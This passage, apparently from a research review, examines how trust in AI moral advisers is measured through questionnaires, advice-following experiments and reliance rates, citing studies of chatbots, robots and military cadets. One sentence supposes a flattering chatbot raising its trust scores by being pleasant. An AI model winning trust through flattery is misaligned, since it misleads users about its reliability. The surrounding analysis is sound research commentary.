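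In 2023, Hoffman and colleagues published the Trust Scale for the AI Context (TAI), which has eight statements rated from 1 to 5. They took the statements from older scales, including the TPA, but gave no statistical evidence that the new combination was valid.

Scharowski and colleagues tested both scales on 1,485 adults in the US. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot said that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The average scores were as follows:

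| Score | Chatbot, working | Chatbot, failing | Car, working | Car, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPA trust (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 1.78 | 4.13 | 1.86 |
| TPA distrust (1 to 7) | 2.13 | 4.60 | 2.63 | 4.69 |
| TAI trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 1.73 | 3.14 | 1.65 |

The TAI did well, with an alpha of 0.95 and a single factor that explained the answers adequately. Whether the system had worked or failed accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

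The TPA did less well. Jian and colleagues had treated it as a measure of one attitude, but a single factor explained the answers poorly. Scharowski and colleagues also recommend dropping two items, and the scores in the table exclude both. "I am familiar with the AI" shared only about a quarter of its variation with the rest of the scale, which is unsurprising because people can be very familiar with something they don't trust. "I am wary of the AI" was related about equally to trust and to distrust.

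People who felt more positive while watching also gave higher trust scores, but the correlations were moderate (0.37 for the TAI and 0.40 for the TPA's trust items). The two trust scores correlated with each other at 0.93, which suggests that neither scale simply measured mood. Liking an adviser is different from being in a good mood during a video, though, and a flattering chatbot could gain points on the TAI just by being pleasant, because one item is "I like using the system for decision making". *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier paper by Hoffman and colleagues, lists the same statement in an older scale, alongside "I feel a sense of attachment to using the system".

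The test of whether scores respond to trustworthiness was also easy, because almost any question about trust would separate a chatbot that correctly states the colour of the sky from one that doesn't. An ethical adviser's failures are usually subtler, and the study doesn't show whether either scale would detect them.

Comparisons between advisers are probably safer than absolute scores. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original TPA is skewed towards positive ratings. An average slightly above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system.

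### Trust and distrust in the same adviser

Reversing the TPA's negative items and averaging all the items into one score treats distrust as just the absence of trust. Scharowski and colleagues advise against this because a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better.

Two people can give the same trust score for different reasons. For example, a nurse who has used an AI triage adviser for months might admire its estimates of urgency but suspect that it follows a hidden policy. Another nurse might give the same score because they have barely seen the adviser.

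| | Trust (6 items) | Distrust (4 items) | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced nurse | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| New nurse | 3 | 2 | 4.2 |

The single score is the average of all ten items after the distrust ratings are reversed, so that 5 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 6. Both nurses get the same score, although one has strong reasons both to trust and to distrust the adviser and the other has few reasons to do either. The hospital would need to investigate the first nurse's suspicion, while the second nurse mostly needs more experience with the adviser.

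Scharowski and colleagues describe someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references. They consider this mixture of high trust and high distrust desirable when a system is good at one task and bad at another.

Their results offer some support for treating trust and distrust as separate. The two had a correlation of −0.67, but some of this came from combining people who had watched systems work with people who had watched them fail. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.4 among people who watched the same video. Trust and distrust were also linked to different emotions. Distrust was linked more strongly to negative feelings (0.46) than to positive ones (−0.14), while trust was linked slightly more strongly to positive feelings (0.40) than to negative ones (−0.32).

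The wording of the items could also explain this result, because all the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so they would score high on both trust and distrust, which would make the two look more independent than they are. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reversed three of the TAI's items to try to counter this habit.

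The items also differ in subject, since most of the distrust items are about deceit, intentions or harm, while the trust items include reliability and dependability. The analysis may therefore partly have separated doubts about a system's morals from confidence in its performance. To rule this out, a researcher could have people rate trust and distrust in the same quality, for instance with "I trust it to be honest" and "I expect it to deceive me".

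Each video showed a system that either worked or failed, so none gave people good reasons for both trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues accept that their design can't show whether trust has one dimension or two. The two-factor model also fitted well for only one of the four videos. Reporting two scores is still sensible, because a researcher can combine them later but can't recover them from a single average.

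### What the scales miss in ethical decisions

Sorting the items by subject shows how much each scale covers. Some items could go in more than one row.

| Subject | TPA | TAI |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Dependable; reliable | Works well; predictable; correct all the time; gives the right answers; works quickly; better than a novice |
| Honesty, intentions or harm | Deceptive; underhanded; suspicious intent, actions or outputs; harmful outcome; has integrity | None |
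| General attitude | Wary; confident; provides security; can trust | Wary |
| Familiarity or liking | Familiar | Like using it |

Six of the TAI's eight items are about performance, and none is about morals. The TPA covers morals better, with five of its twelve items on honesty, intentions or harm. But its one positive moral item, "has integrity", counts for only a sixth of the revised trust score. Someone who rated an adviser 1 for integrity and 6 on the other five trust items would give it an average trust score of 5.2, well above the working chatbot's 4.53.

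The distrust score might reveal that person's doubts, but a high score may not show whether people think an ethical adviser is lying or just bad at its job. The failing chatbot only got things wrong, yet its distrust score was more than twice the working chatbot's. Perhaps participants thought nobody could make such basic mistakes by accident. They may also have used the negative items to express general disapproval.

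Neither scale has an item about whose values the adviser serves. The closest is the TPA's item on suspicious intent, but an adviser can openly serve the wrong people. Suppose a hospital's triage software gives some weight to cost, as the hospital has announced. A nurse who objects to the policy could truthfully rate the software as reliable, honest and predictable, and still not want it to rank patients. The nurse's high trust score and low distrust score would not show the objection.

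Some TAI items are also hard to answer about ethical advice. A person whose chatbot advised moving an ailing parent into a home may have no way to tell whether this was one of "the right answers". They could rate the chatbot's knowledge of care homes, or take "right" to mean that the chatbot agreed with them, so two people might give the same rating for different reasons.

Researchers could add questions for this purpose, as the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust does for sincerity and ethics. *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, 2025) presents a questionnaire on health advice that scores trust and distrust separately. A version for ethical advice might include questions about whose interests people think the adviser puts first, and whether they think it gives their family or their patients as much weight as they would. It would still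 record only what people believe, so the nurse whose managers had lied about the ranking would have given confident but wrong answers.

### Whether asking about trust changes it

A questionnaire could weaken the unquestioning trust that Nguyen describes. Psychologists call a related phenomenon the question-behaviour effect, in which answering questions about something changes how people then act.

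Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, looked for this effect in an experiment where 149 people made decisions about patterns in abstract pictures with recommendations from an AI. Some participants filled in a trust questionnaire before the first of the task's two blocks and others before the second, and the questionnaire was either long or short. Neither its timing nor its length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took.

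This is reassuring, but the study was fairly small. With about 75 people on each side of a comparison, it would probably have detected only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. Participants had also only just started using the AI, so they had little unquestioning trust to lose. A nurse who has accepted rankings for months without questioning them might react more strongly to a page of questions about deception.

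The participants also had a better guide than their own attitudes, because Schrills and colleagues had told them how reliable the AI was. They followed the AI about as often as its stated reliability warranted, and their trust ratings had little connection with how much they relied on it. Developers can't give a reliability figure for advice about whether to accept a promotion, so users of an ethical adviser may depend more on their attitudes. A questionnaire that changed those attitudes could then have more effect.

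### Preferring a human before and after seeing the advice

Researchers can also ask people which adviser they would choose. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human adviser to an algorithm that is at least as good. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested for it with twenty dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*, including one about infidelity and one about moving someone's unattended gear on a beach. GPT-4 answered the same questions, using one of Appiah's replies as a style example.

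In a pilot study, people who didn't know who had written the advice found the two sources about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked the AI's answer 57% of the time. The 187 recruits included academics, four pastors and a rabbi. These experts also chose the AI slightly more often (55.5%), but there were too few to rule out chance.

The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups, and each person considered five of the dilemmas.

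| What participants saw | What they chose between | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Getting advice from "a human expert" or "an AI such as ChatGPT" | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 46.3% | 53.7% |

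Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% mainly to people seeing how good the AI's advice was. But the first group chose whose advice they wanted, while the second judged which of two texts was more useful. The researchers acknowledge that this change of question may explain part of the drop. Someone might think the AI wrote the better answer about a partner's affair and still want to talk to a person, who could be held to account or might have been through something similar.

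The human alternative also differed between the groups. The first group could imagine any expert they liked, perhaps a wise priest or a therapist, but the second group judged one columnist's answer. A better test would show people both answers and then ask whose advice they wanted on their next dilemma.

The advice itself probably had some effect. In four of the twenty dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after seeing its answer. These tended to be less emotional questions, like the one about the beach gear, on which Appiah gave clear instructions and the AI was more abstract. The change of question alone would not easily explain why preferences moved in the opposite direction on some dilemmas.

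The comparison between the second and third groups is much easier to interpret, because both answered the same question about the same texts. Naming the sources raised the human's share by about seven percentage points. Participants also rated the usefulness of each answer from 1 to 7. Appiah's answers scored 0.28 points higher than the AI's when people knew the sources. When they didn't, his answers scored 0.11 points lower, which could be due to chance.

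This effect is real but modest, and aversion to AI may not explain all of it. The labels identified one answer as an AI's and the other as a human expert's, so some of the seven points could reflect respect for the expert.

It is also unclear whether the first group's preference counts as algorithm aversion, which by definition means preferring a human to an algorithm that is at least as good. The study measured how useful people found the advice, not whether it was right. People who had seen none of the AI's answers could reasonably prefer an expert.

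### Agreement and the suspected source

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. In a moral Turing test, the answers are moral judgements, and in a comparative version the judge decides whose judgements are better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran both versions with 286 US adults in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). Participants read ten pairs of short explanations of why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, a university student had written one explanation and GPT-4 had written the other.

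At first, participants didn't know an AI was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated the AI's explanations as more intelligent, fair and trustworthy, though not more compassionate. On average, they chose the AI as the more trustworthy author in about 1.5 more pairs than they chose the student. Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that an AI had written half the explanations and asked which ones. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time.

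Yet when the participants rated how willing they would be to ask an AI for moral advice, from 1 to 5, they averaged only 2.38, even though they had already read ten AI explanations and tended to prefer them. Nobody had asked them beforehand, so we can't tell whether reading the explanations changed their willingness. But the result suggests that people can admire an AI's moral writing without wanting its advice, which is another reason to keep the two questions in Meincke and colleagues' experiment separate. Explaining why armed robbery is wrong is also much easier than advising someone on a real dilemma, and the AI's explanations were compared with students', not a professional ethicist's.

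Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, examined whether people's agreement with a judgement depends on who they think made it. They collected answers to sixty scenarios from people and from two older OpenAI models in the GPT-3.5 family. Another 230 people read judgements and the reasons for them, guessed whether each came from a human or an AI, and said whether they agreed. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct guess. In the first two sets of answers, one for each model, they guessed correctly 64% and 71% of the time.

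Whether participants agreed more with the humans depended on the type of question. They preferred human answers to questions with no moral stakes, but agreed more with the newer model in dilemmas where the person had to do the harm directly, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five others. Overall, participants agreed less with judgements they believed came from an AI, whatever the true source. The one clear exception was the newer model's set of direct-harm dilemmas, where this belief made no significant difference.

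Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter and include typing errors. This made the AI harder to detect, but people still agreed less with answers they thought it had written.

They call this an anti-AI bias, but participants formed their own beliefs about the source, so disagreement could have shaped those beliefs. Someone who found a judgement repellent might have concluded that only a machine could have written it. Expectations about AI could also explain the link. Words such as "lives" and "save", which often signal a cost-benefit argument, tended to go with disagreement, and in the rewritten set participants also took such language as a sign of AI. A person who dislikes these arguments and expects machines to make them would both disagree with the answer and guess that an AI wrote it, even with no bias against AI as such.

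Meincke and colleagues' second and third groups provide better evidence that the source itself matters, because participants were randomly assigned to see the labels or not. To completely separate the effect of participants' beliefs about the source from the effect of the content, an experimenter would have to randomly label the same judgement "human" or "AI", which means deceiving some participants.

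Garcia and colleagues found the link between belief and disagreement in all three kinds of scenario, and it was strongest for the questions with no moral stakes. Some of people's apparent reluctance to take moral advice from AI may therefore be a reluctance to take its advice on anything they see as a matter of judgement.

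## Reading trust from what people do

People who say they would rather not take moral advice from an AI may still act on it once they have read it. Researchers therefore also record what people do with advice, and many treat following it as a sign of trust. Unlike questionnaires, behaviour can reveal an attitude without people having to understand or report it. But people also follow advice for reasons that have little to do with trust, and some would have made the same decision anyway.

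### Four measures of following advice

Agreement is the share of decisions that match the advice. It is easy to measure because it takes only one decision per person, but it includes people who would have chosen the recommended option anyway. If 80% of nurses put a certain patient first when an adviser recommends it, and 75% do so without an adviser, the advice has changed few decisions. Researchers can isolate the effect of the advice by giving opposite recommendations to randomly chosen groups and comparing their decisions.

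To measure switching, researchers have people make a decision, read the advice and decide again, then count how many changed their answer. This excludes people who agreed with the advice from the start. However, some people change their answer whenever they are asked twice, and asking again right after a recommendation suggests that the experimenter expects a change. A group that answers twice without advice would show how much switching happens without it.

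Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the adviser:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose someone rates, from 1 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly), whether an ailing parent should move into a home. They start at 2, the adviser's answer is 5, and they move to 3. The weight is (3 − 2) / (5 − 2), or one third. It would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it completely. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice. When someone's first answer matches the adviser's, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave these people out, though some of them may trust the adviser a great deal.

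The formula suits estimates of quantities, such as how many kilograms a person weighs, because every kilogram is the same size. Steps on a moral scale may not be equal. Moving from 2 to 3 takes someone from opposing the care home to being undecided, which might be a bigger change of mind than moving from 3 to 4. Averages can also mislead, because the average weight is 0.5 both when ten people each move halfway to the advice and when five adopt it and five ignore it.

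Delegation means letting the AI system decide or act in one's place. It is the most demanding of the four measures because people give up the chance to review and reject a recommendation. But the result depends heavily on the alternatives people are offered. The medics in McVay and colleagues' study, for example, could choose only between two AI systems.

All four measures assume that people are free to ignore the adviser. None of them shows whether following the advice was a good idea.

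### An algorithm that imitates criminals

If following advice reflects trust, people should follow it less when they learn something bad about its source. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, tested this with three online experiments in March 2021. This was more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so few participants would have had much experience with chatbots. Participants only read about an imaginary algorithm and its one-sentence verdict.

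The 1,593 Americans in the final sample each faced a choice between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter who thought the stranger was the better candidate but felt an obligation to the friend. Others played a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, one run by a friend, or a health official with one place to fill on a waiting list for kidneys. An adviser told them that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or unacceptable, and software picked the verdict at random. Participants then rated their inclination on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger). They knew that nobody would find out whether they had followed the advice.

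The description of the adviser varied between experiments. In the first, the adviser was described as either an impartial human or an algorithm that imitated decisions based on the judgements of impartial humans. In the second, participants read that nobody knew what the algorithm based its advice on. In the third, the adviser was described as either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals.

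| Adviser | Effect of the advice on inclination (points out of 100) | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16.0 | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 12.8 | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 | 21% | 32% |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 | 28% | 27% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 | 15% | 36% |

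Participants disregarded the human criminal's advice, but the algorithm that imitated criminals influenced them about as much as the impartial human did. Learning that an algorithm's basis was unknown also made little difference.

The percentages also show why agreement alone is a poor measure of trust. When the algorithm that imitated impartial humans advised against favouring the friend, 80% of participants chose the stranger, but 66% did so even when the same algorithm said that favouring the friend was fine. Reversing the advice therefore changed the result by only 14 percentage points. Participants who chose the stranger in the second group hadn't necessarily rejected the advice, either, because they could accept that favouring the friend was fine and still prefer the better candidate.

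The experiments don't establish that the five kinds of adviser fall neatly into two groups. With roughly fifty people for each combination of adviser, verdict and story, the estimates are imprecise. In the first experiment the algorithm's influence was about 3 points weaker than the human's, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 points weaker to 7 points stronger. The difference between the criminal and the algorithm that imitated criminals is much larger, 16 points, but Krügel and colleagues didn't assign people to those two advisers at random. They ran the algorithm's part first and recruited people for the criminal's part afterwards. Men made up about 40% of the earlier group and 63% of the later one. Controlling for sex, age and a few attitudes hardly changed the result, but the groups might have differed in other ways.

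People also have reasons to treat a criminal and the algorithm differently. A single criminal may have a motive for giving the advice, while an algorithm that imitates many criminals gives something closer to a consensus, and criminals often know what is right even if they don't do it. Participants could also assume that an organisation had a good reason to install the software. Krügel and colleagues suspect something like this in their second experiment, where the algorithm's stated purpose was to tell people whether favouring a friend was acceptable. Without knowing more about it, participants may have assumed it was fit for that purpose.

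Krügel and colleagues conclude that people "overtrust" AI. But they did not ask participants how much they trusted the adviser, so the conclusion depends on inferring trust from behaviour.

A more recent experiment measured both and gave people first-hand evidence that an adviser was bad. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had 490 people in the UK try a chatbot named AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o secretly instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50.

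Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma that participants had already answered. In one of the two dilemmas, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Some participants read advice to keep the promise and others read advice to take the money. The two groups' answers moved apart by about 24 points out of 100 when the chatbot had been useful and by about 29 when it had been useless. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how far its advice moved people's answers. Yet participants rated the useless version as much less trustworthy and said they would be less willing to follow its advice.

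### Cadets who changed their answers twice

Participants in online experiments meet an adviser for a few minutes at most. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months. As part of a course, the cadets practised command and control in a simulated operations centre, where the adviser gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

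At the end, the cadets considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. They had five options.

| Option | Who dies | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians | 4 million |

Each cadet answered three times, first before any advice. The assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favours option 5, and they answered again. Finally, it recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours option 1, and they answered a third time.

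After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer, and the median rose from 2 to 3. A person who moved from 2 to 3 would have a weight of advice of one third, as in the care home example. But the change in the median describes individual cadets poorly, because about half of them didn't change their answer.

The robot changed the answers of 20 of its 41 cadets (49%), and the human changed those of 10 of 21 (48%). With groups this small, the true rates could still differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The study is good evidence that a robot can influence such decisions, but only weak evidence that it does so exactly as well as a person.

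Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation, 28 changed it again after the second, and 16 of the 30 ended up back where they had started. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change by combining the advice with their own beliefs, but most of them seem simply to have followed the latest advice. Across the whole sample, 20 cadets finished on a different answer from the one they began with, and 19 of those answers were more protective of civilians than before. So at least 13 of the 14 had moved from their starting point in the direction of the latest advice, and hardly any cadets kept the change they had made after the first.

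It is hard to tell how much of the second change the advice caused. All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered again without a recommendation. Some who had agreed to sacrifice civilians may have regretted it and would have returned to their first answer whatever the assistant said. But regret can't easily explain the 19 who went past their first answer. The second recommendation probably influenced them somewhat, although a third chance to think about the question might have had the same effect.

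Reversing the order of the advice for half the cadets would have helped, because the two kinds of advice may not be equally persuasive. In Wolff's *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), a dissertation with four studies of moral advice, rule-based advice reliably changed decisions about sacrificing people, while outcome-based advice had little effect. In another of the studies, people decided before they saw any advice. Those who had chosen the outcome-based option in such dilemmas were especially likely to give it up when the advice opposed it. A recommendation to spare civilians might therefore have influenced the cadets more than one to minimise total deaths, even if they had seen it first. Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers in any of the four studies.

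In their written explanations, several cadets in the robot group denied that the robot had any moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others would use it for intelligence but not for advice. In the human group, one cadet called the adviser an idiot and another couldn't remember who he was, but nobody questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

These comments seem inconsistent with the robot's influence, but the cadets who doubted it may not be the ones it influenced. Tossell and colleagues don't report how many of the doubters changed their answers, and at least one didn't follow the first recommendation. The comments also show that cadets could adopt a recommendation without crediting the robot. Many who moved towards option 5 explained that it meant fewer deaths, which was the robot's argument, and presented this as their own reasoning. No more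 than 8% at either stage wrote that they were simply doing what the robot had said.

### Advice with and without reasons

If people adopt an adviser's reasoning as their own, advice with good reasons should persuade them more than a bare recommendation. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether it does.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people went along with a group that gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. It put 18 moral dilemmas to 165 people, including a control group that answered with no outside influence. In one group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. In two others, participants heard a robotic voice they believed was an autonomous AI. One of these groups heard only an answer, while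 the other also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave an answer that went against usual moral norms.

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and clearly more than the AI that gave none. On the study's scale, where a lower score means more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the actors, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them.

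*Justification optional* (Krügel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,269 people considered a single dilemma, whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. Participants received advice with or without an ethical justification, and believed it came from either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. They accepted advice with a justification no more readily than advice without one, whichever adviser they believed it came from. An earlier version of the paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), dates the fieldwork to May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release.

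Landes and colleagues found much the same with a newer model and everyday dilemmas. In their last experiment, 663 people read advice from AdviceAI to take the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online. One group read the advice with good reasons, and another read it with a neutral summary of the dilemma instead, to keep the length equal. The advice without reasons moved people about 7 points out of 100 towards the selfish option. Advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging by the published averages. The study was too small to rule out a modest advantage for reasons, but most of the advice's influence evidently didn't depend on them.

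A third group read absurd reasons, namely that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price. These participants moved about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with advice that seems good enough and check it mainly for signs that something is wrong.

This could reconcile the two papers. Many thoughtful people would defend each choice on the bridge, so a recommendation without reasons wouldn't strike participants as a malfunction. Venerina and colleagues had their AI repeatedly give answers they had chosen because most people would find them wrong. Some participants who heard those answers without reasons thought the AI was badly trained, while some who heard the reasons thought it knew more about ethics than they did. Reasons may make little difference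 when advice already seems acceptable, but may stop people from dismissing advice that would otherwise look like a mistake. An experiment could test this by giving both ordinary and shocking recommendations, with and without reasons.

The studies also differ in ways that could matter. Participants in Venerina and colleagues' study repeatedly listened to a voice and answered aloud, while those in *Justification optional* read one message. The voice also spoke for longer when it gave reasons, and only Landes and colleagues kept the advice the same length.

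Chance and measurement problems are another possible explanation, since Venerina and colleagues had only about forty people in each group and their scoring is hard to follow. They write that the score measures distance from the control group's typical answers, and that a smaller distance means more conformity. But the actors and the AI were supposed to contradict those typical answers, so people who conformed should have ended up further from them. The direction of the advice is also unclear, because they describe the scripted answers as rule-based, yet one of their sample justifications favours an option because it "preserves more lives". Since this evidence is so unclear and the two studies against it are larger, it is more likely than not that reasons usually add little to the influence of acceptable advice.

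Their most useful result for the study of trust comes from comparing what participants said aloud with what they wrote on a form the others couldn't see. In the group with six actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. Many people had evidently agreed with the actors aloud to avoid standing out, while those who agreed with the AI usually wrote down the same answer. One participant explained that a crowd might judge them, but asked what an AI could do to them.

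So even if the AI and the actors produced equal conformity, the behaviour had different causes. People agreed with the actors in public but contradicted them in private, which isn't trust. They still agreed with the AI in private, so they may have trusted it, though several other motives are possible.

### Why people follow advisers they don't trust

*Justification optional* suggests that one motive is convenience, because advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a dilemma. Choosing between a friend and a better-qualified stranger is unpleasant, and a recommendation lets a person stop deliberating. This would explain why human and AI advisers have such similar effects, and why giving reasons adds so little, since a bare recommendation ends the discomfort just as well. It doesn't explain why people ignored the convicted criminal, so the adviser must at least seem acceptable before people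 will use it this way.

A person may also follow advice to escape blame. A recruiter who hires a friend and is later challenged can reply that the software approved it. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' 2021 experiments can't have been trying to escape blame from others, because they knew that nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice, though some may have wanted to excuse the choice to themselves. In real hospitals and offices, other people do find out, so a recommendation is more useful as an excuse. Staff might therefore follow an AI adviser more often than these experiments suggest, without trusting it more.

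Prior agreement can also look like trust, especially when a researcher records only final decisions. Switching and weight of advice can both fail to detect trust that exists. Someone who trusts an adviser completely but already agrees with it will never switch, and a nurse who trusts a triage adviser may still overrule it because she can see that a patient has turned grey.

Questions about trust and decisions about advice also concern different things. People rating an adviser can consider its past performance, its character and what kind of thing it is, while people deciding what to do about the laptop are considering a particular piece of advice. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, 189 people read identical advice that they believed came from either ChatGPT or a man with a doctorate in philosophy. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, and as more trustworthy when he recommended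 the generous option, but his advice influenced them no more than ChatGPT's. Similarly, the drone operators in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study rated the AI's morals below the human's but relied on both about equally.

Someone who thinks a chatbot has no morals can still reasonably take its advice if it raises a point they had overlooked and they weigh that point. But participants who read no reasons had nothing new to weigh except the recommendation, and their decisions moved nearly as far as those of participants who read reasons. Reading the reasons did raise ratings of AdviceAI's trustworthiness. People seem to have used the quality of the argument more to judge the adviser than to make the decision.

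People may also fail to notice that advice has influenced them, in which case their stated distrust would be sincere but would not reliably predict their behaviour. In the 2021 experiments, Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have judged differently without advice. Only 21% to 26% said yes, but more than half thought that most other participants would have judged differently. Krügel and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate how much advice influences them.

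The figures don't clearly show that. Reversing an algorithm's advice changed the share of people who favoured the friend by 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the experiment. If nobody reacted against the advice, it changed the choices of only 11% to 21% of participants, which is no more than the share who admitted to being influenced. That would mean people judged themselves fairly accurately and exaggerated how easily others are led. Krügel and colleagues' interpretation fits better if "a different judgement" includes a small move along the scale, because the advice could have shifted the answers of many people slightly without changing their choice.

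A later experiment by the same researchers, published in 2023, provides better evidence. Participants read ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% said that the advice hadn't influenced their answer. The researchers also asked what participants would have answered without it. Those who had read an argument for the sacrifice should have given about the same answers to this question as those who had read one against it, but the answers still leaned towards the advice each person had read. One of the researchers told the University of Southern Denmark that people didn't realise how much ChatGPT had influenced them. Some may have wanted to look consistent, but many had probably come to believe that they had held the view in the advice all along.

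Questionnaires can't correct for influence that people don't notice, and behaviour alone doesn't show why people followed advice. Researchers can test whether trust is the reason by changing how trustworthy an adviser appears while keeping its advice the same. If it is, people should follow the adviser less when it seems less trustworthy. This happened when the adviser was a human criminal, but not when it was an algorithm that imitated criminals or a chatbot that had just prescribed interpretive dance. In these experiments, then, following an AI's moral advice was poor evidence of trust in the AI.

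The stakes may have been too low for trust to matter. Participants were deciding about an imaginary laptop or job, so bad advice would have had no consequences for them. Someone whose own parent might move into a home has a great deal to lose, so they might remember the potted plants.

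## When trust is deserved, if people disagree about the right answer

A person may be right to follow good advice from an adviser they don't trust, and may be mistaken in trusting an adviser completely. Everett and colleagues distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness, which depends on what the system is like, from its perceived trustworthiness, which depends on people's impression of it. Either can be high while the other is low.

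Calibrated trust is trust that matches the adviser's trustworthiness, a concept Scharowski and colleagues trace to Lee and See. Over-reliance is following advice that should be rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that should be followed. A person with well-calibrated trust can still make either mistake in a particular case. If an adviser is right nine times in ten and a nurse can't tell which answer is wrong, the nurse may reasonably follow all ten and will over-rely once.

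Researchers often discuss calibration without measuring it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and found that none had used a formal calibration analysis. Meteorologists use this kind of analysis when they check whether it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance. In the one experiment that deliberately introduced errors, participants' trust ratings fell more than their reliance did. People who say they trust an adviser less may therefore keep following its bad advice.

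### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that researchers now often use. Both build on the switching method, in which people decide before and after seeing the advice. Cases where the advice matches the first decision don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the adviser or on themselves. The remaining cases give:

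relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice after a wrong first decision / all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right first decision against wrong advice / all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

Suppose a nurse looks at 100 pairs of patients and says which patient in each pair will need intensive care first. An AI adviser gives its own answer, and the nurse chooses again. Hospital records later show which answers were right.

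| Nurse's first choice | Advice | Cases | What the nurse did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Kept the right choice in all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switched in 12, held firm in 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Held firm in 7, switched in 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept the wrong choice in all 10 |

Relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. The nurse under-relied in eight cases and over-relied in three. An older method would also count the ten cases in the last row as over-reliance, although the nurse might have made the same mistakes alone.

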